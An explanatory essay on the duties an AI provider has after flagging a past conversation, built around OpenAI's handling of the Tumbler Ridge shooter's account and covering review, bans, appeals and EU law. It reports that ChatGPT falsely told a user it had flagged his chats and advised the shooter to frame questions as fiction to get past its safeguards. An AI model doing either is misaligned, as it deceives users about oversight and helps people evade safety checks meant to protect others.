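# What an AI provider owes users after flagging a past conversation

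## Flagged conversations and the choices open to a provider

An AI provider, the company that runs a chatbot and holds its users' accounts and conversations, may find signs of danger in a conversation that has already ended. It can then leave the matter alone, write to the user, close the account, tell a parent or a friend, or go to the police. Any of these choices can hurt somebody. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had flagged her conversations and suspended her account. The legal scholar Anat Lior notes in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that the company reportedly did not tell the police. But a mistaken report can send officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel.

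### From stored text to a flag

Providers can review past conversations because they keep what users write. OpenAI saves a chat until the user deletes it and then erases it within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to its *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*. It may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat, which never enters the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also erases deleted chats within 30 days. But if its systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the scores its software gave the text for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI's policy sets no fixed period for flagged prompts, as a respondent on the company's community forum noted in *Data retention policy in chatgpt*. Deleting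 a worrying conversation may therefore leave the provider's copy in place.

No staff could read all of this, so providers use classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether text or an image belongs to some category of harm. In its 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described a classifier whose categories include harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists classifiers among the company's tools, along with blocklists, AI models that reason about a conversation, and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal images. When one of these tools finds a possible sign of danger or a broken rule, the software marks the conversation or account with a flag.

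Trained staff then review at least some of the flagged material and decide what should happen. At OpenAI, they look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time because, as the company concedes, automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing what the person meant. It is unclear how much of the flagged material people read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review.

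Users can easily believe that a conversation has been flagged or reviewed for safety when it hasn't. A chatbot's assurance that it has flagged a conversation is no evidence that it has. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the chats of a user named Brooks, who had fallen into delusions while talking to ChatGPT. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Employees and contractors also read chats for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models.

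### What changes once the conversation is over

When a classifier flags a conversation that is still in progress, the software can block a reply or the chatbot can offer the number of a crisis line. A retrospective flag is one that the provider raises or reviews after the conversation has ended, when it is too late to change the chatbot's replies.

The chatbot may have answered the user badly. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, so that the chatbot might point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. A reviewer who opens an old conversation can therefore find both that the user was in danger and that the provider's own product made the danger worse.

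The reviewer also does not know how the user is now. Someone who wrote in despair on Sunday may feel foolish about it by Wednesday, or may be much closer to acting, and the reviewer cannot tell which from the text. To find out, the provider has to make contact outside the chat or wait for the user to return. For users who return, OpenAI has developed "safety summaries", notes that give ChatGPT the relevant safety context. The company reported that in its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. This seems a real gain, but it does not help people who never open the app again.

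A retrospective flag is hard to ignore because the provider may hold information nobody else has. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her parents had noticed her sleeplessness and anxiety but attributed them to job hunting. Storing a conversation doesn't mean the provider knows what it contains, since it's possible that nobody has read it. A flag brings the conversation to the provider's notice, and once a reviewer has read it, someone at the company knows what the user wrote.

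### Three kinds of danger

Providers look mainly for three kinds of danger to people: violence against others, suicide or self-harm, and the sexual abuse of children. They began looking for these at different times. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

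When a conversation is flagged for violence, the person at risk is someone other than the user and may not know about the threat. The evidence is usually what the user wrote, and people write violent things for many reasons, including fiction, anger and curiosity about the news. The provider has to guess whether the user intends harm, and if it thinks the threat is real, only a third party such as the police can do much about it.

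With suicide and self-harm, the person at risk is the user, who can often help protect themselves. Punishing them is a poor response. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using its services to promote or facilitate suicide, but a person who confides that they want to die has not obviously broken that rule, so a flag for danger does not necessarily indicate misconduct. The case for calling the police is also weaker, or at least more contested. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing users' privacy.

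Child sexual abuse material differs because the file or the request can itself be the offense, so a reviewer who finds a known abuse image doesn't need to predict what the user will do next. Reports also have a fixed destination, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that passes them to police. Reporting is therefore routine. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, while Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, puts the company's referrals to police over three months in the hundreds.

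The categories overlap in practice. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself as well as others. A reviewer who sees only despair or only rage in a conversation may respond to the wrong danger.

### The possible responses

A provider can respond to a flagged conversation in ways that range from doing nothing, the least intrusive for the user, to calling the police, the most intrusive. It can also combine responses.

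Taking no action protects the privacy of a user who was harmless, and it costs the provider almost nothing. If the flag was right, the harm falls on the user or on anyone the user goes on to hurt. Jonathan Gavalas, a young man in Florida, took his own life in October 2025 after forming what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Google's chatbot Gemini. According to Lior, the father alleges that Google had flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it or cutting it off.

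A message to the user keeps the matter between the provider and the user. It might give a helpline number or ask how the person is. It may help a user in distress a good deal, but it also tells a harmless user that a stranger has read their conversation, which may alarm them. It does very little for a threatened third person, and it could tip off someone who is planning an attack. Providers sometimes also use messages against misconduct. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, of November 2026, announced interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help.

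Account action means a warning, restriction, suspension or ban. People who seek child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT can face a warning, a temporary suspension or permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. When the product stops assisting the user, the provider benefits, and so does anyone whom that assistance endangered. The user loses the service and perhaps the work stored in it, and a suicidal user may lose the one place where they were talking. A ban also leaves a dangerous person free and out of the provider's sight, which is why the Tumbler Ridge suspension did not settle whether OpenAI had done enough.

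A provider can notify someone close to the user who can check on them in person. OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Adults can name a trusted contact, whom the provider may notify if the user seems to be at risk. Because the user chooses this person in advance, contacting them respects the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* limits the feature to serious concerns about self-harm. ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified, and reviewers then assess the case, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature*. The user gives up some confidentiality, and the contact takes on a frightening task, probably without training. In some families, the parent is the cause of the distress. Notification also can't help adults who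 haven't named a contact.

The most serious response is a referral, in which the provider reports a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative, rather than handing over data that the police have asked for. Officers might investigate a threat or make a welfare check, which is a visit to see whether a person is safe. A threatened person has the most to gain. The greatest harm falls on the user, because a visit from armed police, unlike the loss of an account, cannot be reversed on appeal. Referrals also affect police, who spend time on unfounded reports, and other users, who learn that a private conversation may end up in a police file.

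### One message, several outcomes

Suppose a user tells a chatbot late on a Tuesday, "It ends on Saturday. I know where my dad keeps the key to the gun cabinet." The chatbot replies with a helpline number, and the user closes the app. A classifier flags the exchange, and a reviewer opens it on Thursday.

If the earlier messages are scenes from a play and the line belongs to a character, the reviewer will probably dismiss the flag. If there are no earlier messages, and the user has since come back to ask about bus times, a short message offering help may seem enough. If the user wanted the chatbot to sharpen the line before sending it to a former flatmate to scare him, that is intimidation, which OpenAI forbids, and the provider could suspend the account even if the reviewer doubts that the user means it.

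If the user had spent weeks writing about hopelessness, the same words would look like a plan for suicide. The provider might then notify a parent if the user is 16 and the accounts are linked, or a trusted contact if the user is an adult. Here the father could move the key, which no helpline can do. If the user had written on Monday that the manager who fired him would be at a certain bar on Saturday night, the reviewer would have reason to call the police.

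If the backlog is longer, the reviewer doesn't read the conversation until the following Monday, after Saturday has passed. By then the user may be dead, or may have had a bad evening and forgotten it, and the response that was right on Thursday may be useless or absurd.

### What "owes" can mean, and to whom

At least three parties have a claim on the provider. The flagged user has an interest in help, privacy and fair treatment, and keeps some of that interest even if the flag was correct. A person threatened in a conversation or a child shown in an abuse image also has a claim, though they may never have used the chatbot and have no agreement with the company. The third party is all other users, whose conversations pass through the same classifiers. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threatening users to the police, the Futurism journalist Noor Al-Sibai described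 people as incensed. They objected to the scanning of everyone's chats as well as to the reports.

A provider's duties to these people can be legal, moral, or based on its own promises, and much of the public argument confuses the three. American law requires a provider to report apparent child sexual abuse material that it learns of on its service. Legal guidance on threats of violence is far more limited, and Lior calls the rules on what AI companies owe users and the public "deeply unclear".

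A promise is whatever the company has publicly committed to do, and its strength depends on the verb. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats against others to law enforcement; by April 2026 it wrote "we notify law enforcement" where the risk is imminent and credible. Its commitment to the flagged user is weaker. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), a user who loses an account can appeal, but the company says only that it "may" explain its reasons. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as OpenAI has done several times.

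A provider that has flagged a past conversation may have a moral obligation to act. Lior sets out the reasoning behind the therapist's duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens: someone who has special knowledge of a serious danger and can do something about it may have to act. That reasoning seems to apply with more force where the chatbot's own replies contributed to the danger. But intervening is not always morally right. A user who told a chatbot what they could tell nobody else has some claim to confidentiality, which the provider has to weigh against the claim of a stranger who does not know that anyone has threatened them.

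## How a flag becomes a decision: the Tumbler Ridge case

The Tumbler Ridge case probably offers the fullest public record of a provider deciding what to do about a flagged conversation, though the record is patchy. OpenAI has confirmed the outline, but many of the details come from leaks, lawsuits and heavily redacted police documents. OpenAI did not publish a detailed description of its review process until April 2026, ten months after it reviewed the shooter's account, so its staff may have worked somewhat differently at the time. The basic process was probably similar, since OpenAI described human review and possible reports to the police in August 2025, according to Gizmodo.

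### The process OpenAI published

The process starts with classifiers and the other automated tools described above. OpenAI does not state how strong a signal must be to raise a flag. This threshold matters because reviewers are unlikely to see a dangerous conversation that falls below it. In a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy promised that the company would periodically reassess these thresholds for violence (O'Leary, 2026).

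A trained reviewer can then dismiss the flag, find that the user broke a rule, or pass the case up for closer study. The reviewer can also "deprioritize" the case as low risk, which presumably means it waits behind others. Reviewers work under confidentiality rules that limit their access to user data. OpenAI does not say how many reviewers it employs, how long a flag waits, or what share of flags reviewers dismiss.

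Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff rate the overall risk using "structured criteria". In threat assessment generally, that means a fixed set of factors that every assessor must consider, which should make decisions more consistent than intuition would. OpenAI has not said what its factors are or how it weighs them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said in September 2026 that its standards serve "to minimize discretion" (MobileSyrup, 2026), but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the standards.

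The investigation can end in dismissal, a ban, a referral to the police, or both a ban and a referral. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Most bans for violence involve only the company and the user. If staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline for its count of recent referrals, so the count does not show how often a deeper investigation leads to one. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral. It also does not say who makes the final decision on referrals, which became a point of dispute in the Tumbler Ridge case.

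OpenAI has since announced plans to intervene earlier. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

### June 2025: the flag and the disagreement

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of about 2,700 people. OpenAI has confirmed this, crediting "automated tools and human investigations" that look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" (CJDC-TV, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*). According to O'Leary, human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. Michigan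 Public (2026) reported that a complaint filed for an injured child describes the flag more specifically, as "gun violence activity and planning".

OpenAI has not published what she wrote. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones printed what it described as extracts from her conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed the account because she had asked for advice on scenarios for a mass killing at a well-known, real shopping mall. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. She had apparently also made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), which gives the detail about the mall some indirect support. It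 is unclear whether anyone reviewing the account at OpenAI knew about the game.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which relied on earlier reporting by The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees read the flagged conversations. Some of them wanted to call the Canadian police because they saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". The company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for a referral. Mother Jones (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI had later confirmed the sequence of events. O'Leary's letter confirms the review, the ban and the decision not to refer, but does not mention how many people read the conversations or whether they disagreed.

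Who overruled the staff, if anyone did, is still disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints filed that September by people who were present at the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police, and that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overrode them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but may not yet be able to prove. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him and apply the company's standards without regard to politics or publicity. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

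Even without the allegation about Lehane, the reported disagreement is awkward for OpenAI. The employees who wanted to call the police reportedly described the risk as imminent, the same word the company uses for cases it refers to the police. If that is accurate, they applied the same rule as their leaders and reached the opposite conclusion.

### From the ban to the apology

OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second one. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it did not detect her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. In unconfirmed magazine extracts from that account, ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fictional or hypothetical. The Canadian Press' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*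 (2026) shows that details of her conversations about guns were still emerging in November.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother, Jennifer Strang, and her 11-year-old half-brother, Emmett Jacobs, at the family home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed Shannda Aviugana-Durand, an education assistant, and five pupils aged 12 and 13, before killing herself. According to The Next Web, 27 people were injured.

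OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, only after the attack, an RCMP spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The FBI also passed on some of the information, telling the RCMP that OpenAI had found two accounts, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. The public learned of the June ban about ten days after the attack, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the confirmation on February 21.

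Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives the following Tuesday, and O'Leary's letter came two days later. O'Leary voluntarily committed to a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and further work on the criteria for referrals.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in an open letter to the town dated April 23. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and The Next Web noted that Altman made no specific policy commitments and did not acknowledge that employees had recommended a report. The apology is consistent with O'Leary's statement that the account had fallen below the threshold. Together, they suggest that the company thinks its staff followed the rule correctly but that the rule was too strict.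 The plaintiffs say the case met even that strict rule, which would be worse for OpenAI.

### What "imminent and credible" requires

In February 2026, OpenAI described its threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The company has not published definitions of these words, but their ordinary meanings set a high threshold.

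To judge a risk credible, a reviewer needs some reason to believe that the user means what they write and could do it. A user who describes a massacre in the voice of a character gives little evidence of intent. A user who threatens to blow up a government building but has no idea how to make a bomb may have the intent without the ability. A risk is imminent if the harm is close, although OpenAI doesn't say whether that means hours, days or weeks. The rule requires both, so it can exclude a believable plan for next year or an implausible threat about tonight.

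The ban had to meet a much lower standard than a referral would have. To ban a user, OpenAI only has to decide whether the user broke its rules, and the evidence for that is in the text. If the decision is wrong, nobody outside the company needs to know. A referral depends on predicting what someone the reviewer has never met will do, and a mistake is harder to undo. It is therefore reasonable to set a higher threshold for referrals than for bans. If a provider used one threshold for both, it would either report many people who were never going to hurt anyone or leave accounts open to people using them to rehearse violence.

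An imminence requirement is harder to defend in this setting. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if someone keeps watching, as a therapist might by seeing the patient again next week. Banning Van Rootselaar undermined that approach because OpenAI could no longer watch the account for later signs. Any such signs could then have appeared only in a new account, and OpenAI failed to connect her new account to her.

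The attack came about eight months after the review. Even if a reviewer in June 2025 had known that the attacker would kill people the following February, the reviewer could have concluded that the threat was not "imminent" in the ordinary sense. The attacker may have had no settled plan in June, and the scenario she reportedly described involved a different place. But a rule that could exclude a correct prediction of a mass shooting seems badly suited to deciding whether to warn the police about one.

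### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a conversation. This implies that reviewers had looked for all three, or at least given them great weight, although OpenAI has not published the old criteria.

A stated target, such as a named person or school, suggests that the user has moved beyond general anger. Access to a weapon affects whether they could carry out the plan, and a date indicates how soon they might. A reviewer who finds all three can cite specific lines as evidence. Without them, the reviewer must infer danger from less direct evidence, perhaps a user's return to the same subject over many weeks or a growing identification with past attackers. This takes more skill, which may be why OpenAI now has mental health and behavioral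 experts help with difficult cases.

O'Leary's wording also suggests a shift from looking for planning to judging risk. She wrote that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", whereas the new criteria cover a "potential risk of imminent violence". A reviewer can see planning in a transcript but has to judge whether a user poses a potential risk. OpenAI still used the phrase "imminent and credible risk" in April 2026, so it seems to have kept the name of the threshold while requiring less evidence to meet it. As a result, it will probably refer more dangerous users to the police, along with more novelists and people who were only venting.

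O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 if the company discovered it today. This is a significant concession, but nobody outside the company can test it while the criteria remain private. OpenAI also made it knowing what happened later. A reviewer who read the same conversations among thousands of others, without that knowledge, might still hesitate.

O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had brought in the outside experts "several months ago", which seems to place at least part of the revision of its criteria before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, a second look at recent bans for violence might have turned up Van Rootselaar's account while a report could still have mattered. O'Leary doesn't mention any such second look, and it is unclear exactly when the new criteria took effect. Whenever a provider lowers its threshold,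 some of the cases it has already closed will meet the new one, and OpenAI's published process does not cover what happens to them. Rereading every old flag would be expensive and would expose more private conversations to staff, but rereading recent bans for violence seems a modest thing to ask.

### Whether a call would have made a difference

The government of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That depends on what the police would have done with the information, and they already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar.

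Officers had gone to her home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health. They had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act, and sometimes she was taken to hospital, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A couple of years before the attack, they had seized guns from the home and returned them after a successful court petition. TechCrunch mentions another call, after she started a fire while on drugs. A sworn police document describes her as "fascinated by firearms", Q107 reported, but an officer wrote it after the shooting. It's not clear how much of this the local police knew in June 2025.

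A report from OpenAI would have added recent evidence that Van Rootselaar was thinking about mass killing, and Canadian law would have given officers several ways to act on it. As Global News explains, police can seize a person's firearms, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person's having them is a safety risk. A judge reviews the seizure within 30 days and can prohibit the person from having guns for up to five years. Anyone, including a relative, can also ask a court for an emergency order that removes a person's guns for up to 30 days, and a court can require someone who lives with that person to store their own guns elsewhere. These powers seem to fit this case, because Van Rootselaar took two guns from her home on the day of the attack, according to The New York Times (2026), and Q107 reported that police found unsecured firearms there afterwards.

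There are good reasons to doubt that a call would have been enough. Police had already removed guns from the house once, and the guns were later returned. Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer who specialized in firearms enforcement, blames gaps in training. He argues in CKPGToday's *A warning unheeded* (2026) that mistakes over seizures and court deadlines could have led to the return of guns that police should have kept. If he is right, OpenAI would have been reporting to a system that had already failed. In the days after the attack, the RCMP also said that it had never previously seized the main gun believed to have been used at the school or the shotgun believed to have been used at the home, and that it did not know where the school gun came from. If those weapons arrived after June 2025, a search that summer would not have found them. A report based on the flagged conversations might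 also have directed police attention to a mall, and officers making a welfare check might have left if the teenager seemed calm.

So the province's "could have" is easier to defend than "would have". The Next Web fairly points out that nobody can know now whether a report would have made a difference, because OpenAI never made one.

A better argument for calling the police is that OpenAI and the RCMP each had only part of the evidence. OpenAI had the conversations but presumably didn't know about the apprehensions or the seized guns. The RCMP knew about those but hadn't seen the conversations. Either part might look inconclusive alone, but together they look alarming. A provider that waits until its own evidence proves an imminent danger may wait too long, since much of the proof may be in a police file it can't see. This argument is weaker for other users, because most people who write about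 violence to a chatbot probably have no such history. When OpenAI reports one of them, the police will have little information to add and can do little more than visit the person.

### What the official inquiries have found

On March 3, 2026, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered a public inquest with a jury of five to seven people (BC Coroners Service, *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The jury can establish facts and recommend changes, but it cannot find anyone legally responsible (Tumbler RidgeLines, *Chief coroner declares inquest, though details are still scarce*). Baidwan said the inquest would examine how services identify and support people in crisis, and might consider how AI companies share information with the police. It will also look at how the killer got the guns (The Canadian Press, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into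 Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Baidwan said he had no authority to compel OpenAI, an American company, to take part (Particle.news, *B.C. Orders Coroner’s Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*), so the inquest may have to proceed without its cooperation.

The inquest has to wait for the RCMP to finish its investigation. The province's public safety minister said in May that the investigation was in its final stages, according to The Canadian Press (2026), but the RCMP still described it as ongoing in late September. As of early December 2026, the Coroners Service does not appear to have announced a date or any findings. The Independent Investigations Office of BC, the province's police watchdog, began considering in February whether the case fell within its mandate, and its *IIO Issues Statement on Investigation in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) lists the file as open. The premier would decide whether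 to hold a wider public inquiry.

Media outlets won the release of hundreds of pages of police documents, but Q107 reported that the authorities had blacked out everything about what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other, on the grounds that releasing it could inspire copycats.

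## Suspending an account, telling the user why, and hearing an appeal

Restricting an account is a much easier step for a provider than calling the police, because it involves no one outside the company. It was the only step OpenAI took against Van Rootselaar in 2025, and she came back on a second account. Account actions differ in what they prevent and in how badly they hurt someone who did nothing wrong.

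### What each kind of account action can do

A warning takes nothing away from the user. OpenAI warns people that their activity may conflict with its rules and that they may lose their accounts for further violations. That may be enough to stop someone who didn't know the rule or assumed nobody was looking. It is unlikely to stop a determined person, who will learn from it what to hide.

A provider can also leave the account open and limit what the chatbot will do. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that if a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The provider can still monitor the user while withholding the most dangerous help, and a mistaken limit does fairly little damage. But the user may never find out about the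 limit, which would leave them unable to appeal it. ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms, reads Anthropic's usage policy as letting the company alter Claude's outputs without telling the user.

A temporary suspension interrupts the user's behavior, and the provider can see whether it continues when they return. This suits someone who was angry for an evening, but for a suicidal user, even a one-day suspension could come at a bad time.

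After a ban, the provider loses sight of the user, who can open another account, go to a competitor, or run a freely available model on their own computer, where no company reviews their conversations. Blocking new accounts helps only if the provider recognizes the person, which may be hard if they use a new email address and phone number. Stricter matching would catch more banned users, but it would also block relatives who share a device with them.

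Providers could close part of this gap by warning each other. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a program through which companies exchange signals about online child sexual exploitation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM [child sexual abuse material] Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Lantern does not cover threats of violence in general. A wider exchange would make bans harder to evade, but one company's mistake could then lead other services to ban an innocent user.

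OpenAI seems to have become more careful about which users it bans. In June 2026, its help page on deactivated accounts listed "violence and self-harm" among the common reasons for closing an account. The November version gives "facilitating violence" as an example and no longer mentions self-harm. It also tells users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. The change is sensible if reviewers follow it, because banning people does not protect them from self-harm.

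Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would notify parents when their teenager loses an account over violence, if the parents have linked their account to the child's. OpenAI can no longer watch a user it has banned, but a parent can, which partly makes up for the loss. There is no equivalent notification when an adult loses an account.

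### What a flagged user can ask for

People who find their account closed will want to know which rule they broke and which conversation was the problem. They may also want to know whether a person read it, whether the police have it, and how to get the decision changed. The companies make some promises about giving reasons and hearing appeals, but very few about the rest.

OpenAI's commitments on notice don't quite match. Its help page says the closure notice contains the reason and the next steps, but *Transparency & content moderation* says only that OpenAI "may" notify users with details and reasons. The help page also has instructions for people who lost access and received no email. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company warns users if it believes their prompts break its rules. It lists general grounds for a ban, such as repeated violations or use from an unsupported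 country, but doesn't commit to telling the user which one applied. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* points out that another Anthropic help page promises a warning before suspension, but in the narrower context of reporting and removing content.

In its 2024 general terms of service, Google promises to give users advance notice of a suspension where reasonably possible, describe its reasons, and let them respond. It makes exceptions where notice could cause harm, break the law or compromise an investigation. A flag for violence could easily fall within those exceptions, so the promise may do little for the users with the most at stake. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, has reserved the right to suspend or terminate accounts at its sole discretion.

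Users need to find the flagged passage before they can explain it. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can retrieve depending on the violation. An export may include the flagged chat without showing which part raised the flag. On their appeals pages, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to telling users whether a person read the conversation or whether anyone outside the company received it.

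OpenAI and Anthropic both hear appeals. OpenAI users can follow a link in the notification email or fill in a form. OpenAI's usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, include the sentence "You can appeal if you think we have made a mistake enforcing policy." Anthropic users must log in with the banned account to use the appeal form. Their right to appeal seems to come from a help page, since ConductAtlas found no such right in Anthropic's usage policy.

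An appeal is worth little unless someone other than the original reviewer reads the conversation alongside the user's explanation and has the power to reverse the decision. The companies do not promise this on their help pages. An appeal can also be too slow to shorten a suspension. In Britain, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing appeals within ten business days, according to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*, and a 24-hour suspension would usually be over by then. The user would still have a reason to appeal, since a mistaken violation left on their record could count against them next time.

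### What European law adds

Users in the European Union may have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a "statement of reasons" when it restricts someone's account because of content they provided. The statement must include the facts and the legal or contractual rule the company relied on, the ways to challenge the decision, and any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision. If the company has the user's contact details, it must provide the statement by the date the restriction starts. Article 17 does not require the company to disclose that it has told the police.

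Article 20 requires online platforms to let users challenge such a decision free of charge for at least six months, and to reverse decisions that turn out to be wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so software alone cannot reject a complaint. If OpenAI or Anthropic had to follow this rule for every ban, European users would have many of the protections that the help pages don't mention.

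It is unclear whether Articles 17 and 20 apply to chatbots. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A chatbot that saves a user's history arguably does this, although storage is hardly its main purpose. Article 20 covers only online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. That probably excludes a private conversation with ChatGPT, but a publicly shared chatbot or video might qualify. Neither article applies to search engines as such, so classifying ChatGPT's search function as one would not settle the question. Article 20 also exempts the smallest companies, which could include the maker of a new companion app.

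OpenAI's cover letter to its 2025 transparency report cites Article 24(1), which applies to online platforms, as well as Article 15(1), which covers intermediaries more broadly. The company therefore seems to accept that at least some of its services are platforms. That does not mean it accepts the same of private chats, where most of the flags discussed here would arise.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, depends less on how one classifies a chatbot. Under Article 15, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. A flag should count as personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's note about a user seems no different. Since Anthropic may keep the safety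 scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, users could still request those scores long after the conversation is deleted.

Two later judgments bear on questions the companies' help pages leave open. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the court held that people can generally learn who actually received their data. A user could rely on this to ask whether the police had received a conversation. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man wanted to know who had looked at his bank records. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why the records were consulted, but generally not the employees' names. By the same reasoning, a ChatGPT user could ask whether and when someone had read a flagged chat.

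None of these cases involved a chatbot, and the right of access has limits. National laws can restrict it to protect criminal investigations, and a company can withhold information if disclosing it would harm other people's rights. A provider would probably also resist disclosing anything that showed users how to stay below its thresholds. Even so, an access request may be the best tool a European user has, and it works whether or not the provider acted on the flag.

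### Whether to tell a user who may be dangerous

The case for telling users why they were suspended is that they may have context the provider lacks, and they can't supply it unless they know what was flagged. A novelist can send the chapter that a threatening line came from, and a nurse can explain why she asked about lethal doses. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, whose members do moderation work, acknowledges in *User Appeals* that no moderation process is completely accurate and describes appeals as a way to find and correct errors.

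The case against notifying users applies to those the provider judged correctly. A man planning an attack who learns that reviewers have read his plan could destroy evidence, attack sooner, or move to a service that doesn't monitor conversations. A notice could also ruin a police investigation that has already begun. A detailed explanation could teach him how to word his next request to avoid being flagged.

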